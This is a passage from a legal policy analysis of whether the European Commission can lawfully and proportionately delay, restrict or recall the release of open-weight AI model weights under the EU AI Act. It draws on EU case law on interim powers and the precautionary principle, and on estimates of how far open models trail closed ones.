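The Court of Justice limited the implied power. Measures must be urgent, temporary and no wider than the situation requires. They must prevent serious and irreparable damage or a situation that is intolerable for the public interest, and the company must keep its essential procedural rights. Article 5(3) sets no time limit, so a court that upheld it would probably interpret it as containing one.

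Camera Care has two weaknesses as a precedent here. First, it concerned competition rules from 1962, and EU legislators have since begun to grant interim powers expressly, so the AI Act's silence is harder to explain as an oversight. Second, the judgment relied on the Commission's power to take binding decisions, whereas Article 93 provides only for requests. It would be inconsistent for the Commission to argue that a request is not binding when a provider wants to challenge one, but that Article 93 is binding enough to imply an interim power. Its defence of Article 5(3) would be more consistent if it accepted that providers can challenge requests.

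Article 5(3) by itself seems more likely to fail than to survive, mainly because Article 101(6) is a narrow basis for it. A court could still uphold an individual order under an implied power from Camera Care, or under Article 93 if the Commission had also cited it and met its conditions. The Commission should cite both Article 5(3) and Article 93 in any interim order. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by adding an interim power to the Act, with a time limit and a prompt hearing.

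A provider would have to treat even a doubtful order as valid until a court ruled, because EU law presumes that the Commission's acts are lawful. If the Commission ordered a company in May 2027 not to publish a model's weights, and the General Court annulled the order in January 2028, the order would still have kept the weights private for eight months.

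## When would restricting an open-weight model be proportionate?

Even where the Commission can restrict a model, EU law requires the restriction to be proportionate. For open-weight models, proportionality depends a good deal on timing. The Commission can probably justify a short delay before release on fairly limited evidence, but would need much stronger evidence for a ban with no end date. The concern with a recall after release is that it may achieve too little.

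### The test and the rights at stake

The usual test for proportionality comes from the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Authorities may prohibit an economic activity only if the ban is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, they must choose the least onerous one, and the disadvantages it causes must not be disproportionate to the aim.

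Article 52(1) of the European Union's *Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2016) sets further conditions for measures that limit a fundamental right. They must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The need for a legal basis adds to the doubts about interim orders.

A provider's freedom to conduct a business and its right to property look like its weaker arguments against a restriction, though it would probably raise them first. Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". Article 17 requires compensation when an authority takes someone's property, but allows the law to regulate how people use it. A company that can't publish its weights still owns them and can sell access to the model.

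Freedom of expression and information (Article 11) and freedom of research (Article 13) may help the provider more. Article 11 also protects people who receive information, such as researchers who want to download a model. EU courts don't seem to have decided whether publishing weights counts as expression. A provider could argue that the weights are a research result for others to study, and the Commission could reply that most people download them to run them, as they would any other software. Even if the provider is right, a ban on publishing the weights would probably respect the essence of both freedoms, because the provider could still publish its methods and test results.

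The rights to life, to physical and mental integrity and to security weigh in favour of restriction. Article 35 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies. The Commission wouldn't have to show that a release threatened any particular person's rights, because Article 52(1) of the Charter also allows restrictions that serve general-interest aims.

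### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a risk before scientists have established how serious it is. The EU treaties mention it only for environmental policy, but in Artegodan v Commission (2002), a case about anti-obesity drugs, the Court of First Instance held that it applies to public health, safety and the environment in all the EU's activities, and that these take priority over economic interests.

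A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital fits this description well, but one that only steals money fits it less well. The court also didn't give safety priority over free expression or research. A research group might therefore have a better case against a restriction than a company that gives away weights to sell hosting.

According to the court's press release on Pfizer, the case about the antibiotic in animal feed, an authority must first obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the urgency allows (*Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, Times Higher Education, 2002). It must then make a political decision about how much risk to accept. The Commission has so far left most of that decision to providers, which set their own risk tiers under the Code of Practice. If it restricted a model, it would have to explain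 what level of risk it was refusing to accept, not just list worrying test scores.

The Commission should normally consult the AI Act's scientific panel as well. In Pfizer, the court expected EU institutions to consult the competent scientific committee unless they had an equivalent scientific basis for acting. They could reject the committee's advice, as the Council did when it banned Pfizer's antibiotic. But as Segnana (2002) notes in *The Precautionary Principle*, their reasons then had to be of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the advice.

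The Commission failed a similar test in Artegodan. In 2000 it ordered the withdrawal of several anti-obesity drugs because, under a new medical consensus, such drugs had to work in the long term. The Court of First Instance annulled the decisions because the Commission lacked competence. It said it would have annulled them even if the Commission had been competent, because the Commission had relied on exactly the same data in 1996, when it kept the drugs on the market. An authority needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts, though it doesn't have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. This standard seems close to the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 of the AI Act requires before the Commission can request mitigation.

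A provider could cite Artegodan if the Commission read its Model Report, raised no objection, and demanded the model's withdrawal a year later based on the same results. The comparison isn't exact, because the drugs' makers had already proved their products safe to get them authorised, whereas AI models don't need authorisation.

The Commission did better in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), a Court of Justice case about the fungicide fenarimol. The United Kingdom had assessed fenarimol and found the risk acceptable, and the Commission first proposed approving it for ten years. After several Member States raised concerns that it might disrupt hormones, the Commission approved it for only 18 months, for crops such as melons and aubergines but not for vines and apples, which had been part of its main market. Fenarimol's maker complained that this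 amounted to a ban.

The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions. International guidelines for testing such effects were still unfinished, and the maker could seek a renewal or add other uses after a full assessment. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* objects that the judgment leaves the Commission with far too much discretion. The criticism is fair because the Court asked for a comprehensive risk assessment but didn't closely examine the one it had. For open weights, Gowan supports a temporary restriction while evaluators develop better tests, but offers less support for a ban with no end date.

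All three cases concerned substances, whose effects scientists can measure in animals or patients. The harm from a model depends on what attackers choose to do with it. An evaluator can check whether the model breaks into a test network, but has little basis for estimating how many people will use it to attack a real one. The Commission would therefore need to explain how the capability shown in the test could plausibly lead to harm.

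The AI Office would also need the test results in time to act before release. In a later pesticide case, C-616/17, the Court of Justice held that legislators must ensure that authorities have enough information to assess the risk, as *Fact or Fiction* explains. By analogy, this supports requiring providers to submit Model Reports some weeks before an open release.

### How much risk does a new open model add?

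If a company published the weights of a model as capable as the best closed model, everyone would get those capabilities sooner. The time open models take to match closed ones gives a rough idea of how much sooner.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months in general capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap is slightly wider than it was in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

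The gap between open-weight models and the frontier seems larger in cybersecurity. In August the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Two months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

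Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform relative to closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

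An order to keep a frontier-level model's weights private might therefore delay the release of an open-weight model at that level by roughly three to seven months, or perhaps a little longer, until somebody else published one. The delay could be longer if other developers would otherwise have learned from the published weights, for example by distilling the model.

The evidence on actual misuse is much weaker. De Gregorio cites a test in which DeepSeek R1 correctly answered over 90% of questions about offensive cyber knowledge, but the questions were multiple-choice. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a stronger result, though it comes from a researcher's test rather than a crime. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

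*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that strained incident responders, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Closed models are better at finding vulnerabilities, and defenders look for them too, so the disclosures aren't clear evidence against open weights. *Beyond the Binary* reported no known widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of July 2025. But attacks are hard to trace to a particular open-weight model, so the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. For now, the Commission would have to base a restriction mostly on tests.

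### What a restriction would cost

The third part of the proportionality test covers the disadvantages for everyone, not just the provider. One of these is weaker competition. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly, and describes fears that cheap open models could ruin the closed labs' profit margins. This would hurt those labs but help their customers, who would lose some bargaining power if regulators kept the best open models off the market.

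Restricting a model would also mean that researchers could no longer study its internal workings, retrain it, or repeat other people's experiments without asking the developer. Much of the research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning depends on having access to the weights. Some developers believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses. A developer could give selected researchers private access to the weights, but it would then choose who could check its claims.

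These benefits are hard to value. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of GDP in the long run, but notes that few studies have looked at open-weight AI. If a new model were restricted, users would also lose only its advantages over the best model they can already download.

The argument that open weights support European independence is harder to dismiss. Mistral AI presents its open weights as part of France's effort to gain sovereignty in AI, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it even if a foreign company stops offering the model through its interface.

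Enforcement could make this worse, because the Commission can compel Mistral much more easily than a developer in Beijing. If it restricted European models while Chinese ones stayed online, European companies could become more dependent on China without being any safer. This is a good reason to avoid restrictions in marginal cases, but not to let anyone publish a model that could shut down those same hospitals.

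### Four measures for one model

Suppose a European company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to publish its weights. Evaluators fine-tune it and have it attempt 20 simulated attacks on company networks. It completes 12, compared with 5 for the best open-weight model already available and 13 for the best closed one. The simulated networks have no staff defending them, so nobody knows how well the model would do against a real company.

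| Measure | Effect on the risk | Main cost | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more weeks of testing before release | Small, but it improves the evidence | A short delay | Almost certainly |
| Six months of access through an interface first | Large, if software makers use the time | No offline use or independent retraining for six months | Probably |
| Retraining on filtered data | Uncertain for cyber skills | About $42 million and several months | Probably not |
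| A ban on publishing the weights | Large, until others catch up | All the benefits of open release | Not on this evidence |

More testing is the easiest measure to defend. The evaluators don't know how the model performs against defended networks, and they could probably find out in a few weeks. The Commission should specify which tests it wants and when the delay ends. Otherwise, repeated requests for tests could turn the delay into a ban without the evidence to justify one.

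Interface access would address the risk itself, because software makers could use the model to fix flaws before attackers had the weights. Six months is roughly the current gap in cyber capabilities, so a much longer delay might achieve little more. Lee's result suggests software makers would also have to get their fixes to users quickly. Hosting a large model could be a serious expense for a small lab without enough servers, so the Commission should let such a lab have a partner host the model or wait.

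Retraining could cost the company more than any other option, including a ban. At the processor speed and price assumed earlier for fine-tuning attacks, repeating the training run would take about 21 million processor-hours and cost about $42 million. Retraining also might not work, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. The Commission would struggle to justify it as the least onerous measure when six months of hosting would probably be cheaper and more effective.

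The answer might be different for biological risks, where filtering training data has worked better in experiments. This is especially so before the main training run starts, because the company would then pay only for the filtering, which is cheap, and wouldn't have to train the model twice. That is another reason for the AI Office to ask about plans for open release when it first hears of a model.

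De Gregorio prefers restricting specific high-risk capabilities to restricting whole models, for example by publishing the core weights and controlling access to the most sensitive parts. This approach would be less onerous than any long delay, but De Gregorio concedes that it is technically challenging, so the Commission couldn't demand it yet.

A ban isn't necessary here, because hosting the model first would provide most of the same protection. A ban would be easier to defend if further tests showed that the model could defeat real defenders and software makers couldn't fix the flaws in time. It would be easier still to defend if the model helped people make biological weapons, because early access helps defenders less against that threat. Even then, Gowan suggests the Commission set a date to review the ban. The company could keep selling hosted access while the ban is in place, if its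 filters were good enough.

### Irreversibility before and after a release

In Pfizer, the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, even though doctors made little use of the related drugs the ban was meant to protect. It accepted early action partly because resistance to antibiotics is "virtually irreversible". The same reasoning applies to the release of model weights, which nobody can undo. If the Commission delays a release by mistake, it can lift the delay later.

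Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a six-month delay costs the provider and its users €20 million, and there is some probability that the release would lead to €1 billion of damage. If the delay would prevent half of that damage, it is worth imposing when the probability is above 4%:

20 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 4%

Now suppose the Commission waits until people have downloaded the weights, and a recall costs just as much but prevents only 5% of the damage:

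20 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000) = 40%

Courts don't weigh rights with a formula like this, and the real numbers would be very uncertain. But weak evidence of a danger can be enough to justify a delay, while much better evidence of the same danger may not justify a recall.

If a 4% chance is enough, this reasoning could also justify delaying almost every capable open model. The Commission would rarely learn that a delay had been a mistake, because nobody would see what the model would have done if released. The case law offers some protection, since the Commission would need a scientific assessment of the particular model and not just a general fear of open weights. Short time limits would help more. If a delay ended unless the Commission produced new evidence, a mistaken one would do much less harm.

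After a release, the Commission will often have better evidence, such as independent tests or an actual attack, but it will be harder to show that a restriction is suitable for achieving its aim. If the stated aim of a recall is to keep the model away from criminals, a provider can point out that criminals already have it. The Commission would do better to state a narrower aim, such as stopping more companies from building on the model or making it harder for casual users to find.

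Judges would probably allow the Commission some discretion. In Gowan, the Court of Justice said it would reject a comparable measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". A recall of a very large model might be upheld, because most people can't run one without a hosting company. A recall of a model that runs on a laptop would be much harder to defend, and the Commission might have to explain why it hadn't just published a warning. European companies that had built products on the model would bear much of the cost of a recall.

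### When similar weights are already public

In the example, the new model was well ahead of any model people could already download. If the best published model had completed 11 of the 20 attacks instead of 5, the company would have a strong argument that a ban was pointless, because attackers who couldn't get the new model's weights would use the published model and do nearly as well.

Wallace and colleagues, writing about gpt-oss, argue that small increases in risk from successive releases add up. If the Commission judged each release separately, it might never find one risky enough to stop.

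The Commission might avoid this problem by following the approach in Alpharma v Council, Pfizer's companion case. The Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without first asking its scientific committee about that product. The court accepted this because the Council knew enough about related antibiotics and had decided to ban all those also used in human medicine. Similarly, the Commission could announce a level of cyber capability above which every developer should host a model before publishing its weights. It would then have to justify the level once, instead of showing that each new model was much more dangerous than the last. It would also treat developers alike, which matters because the Court of Justice requires precautionary measures to be objective and non-discriminatory.

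A common level only works if most developers respect it. If a Chinese company publishes the next step anyway, an order against Mistral changes who publishes it but does little to slow the accumulation. The argument from small steps therefore supports common rules, preferably agreed with other countries, much more strongly than it supports a single order against whichever company is easiest to reach.

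The provider's argument also weakens its objection to a short delay, because people lose little by waiting for a new model if they can already download one that is nearly as good. The provider would have its best case if its model were much better than existing ones at useful work, such as translation or medical research, but no better at attacks.
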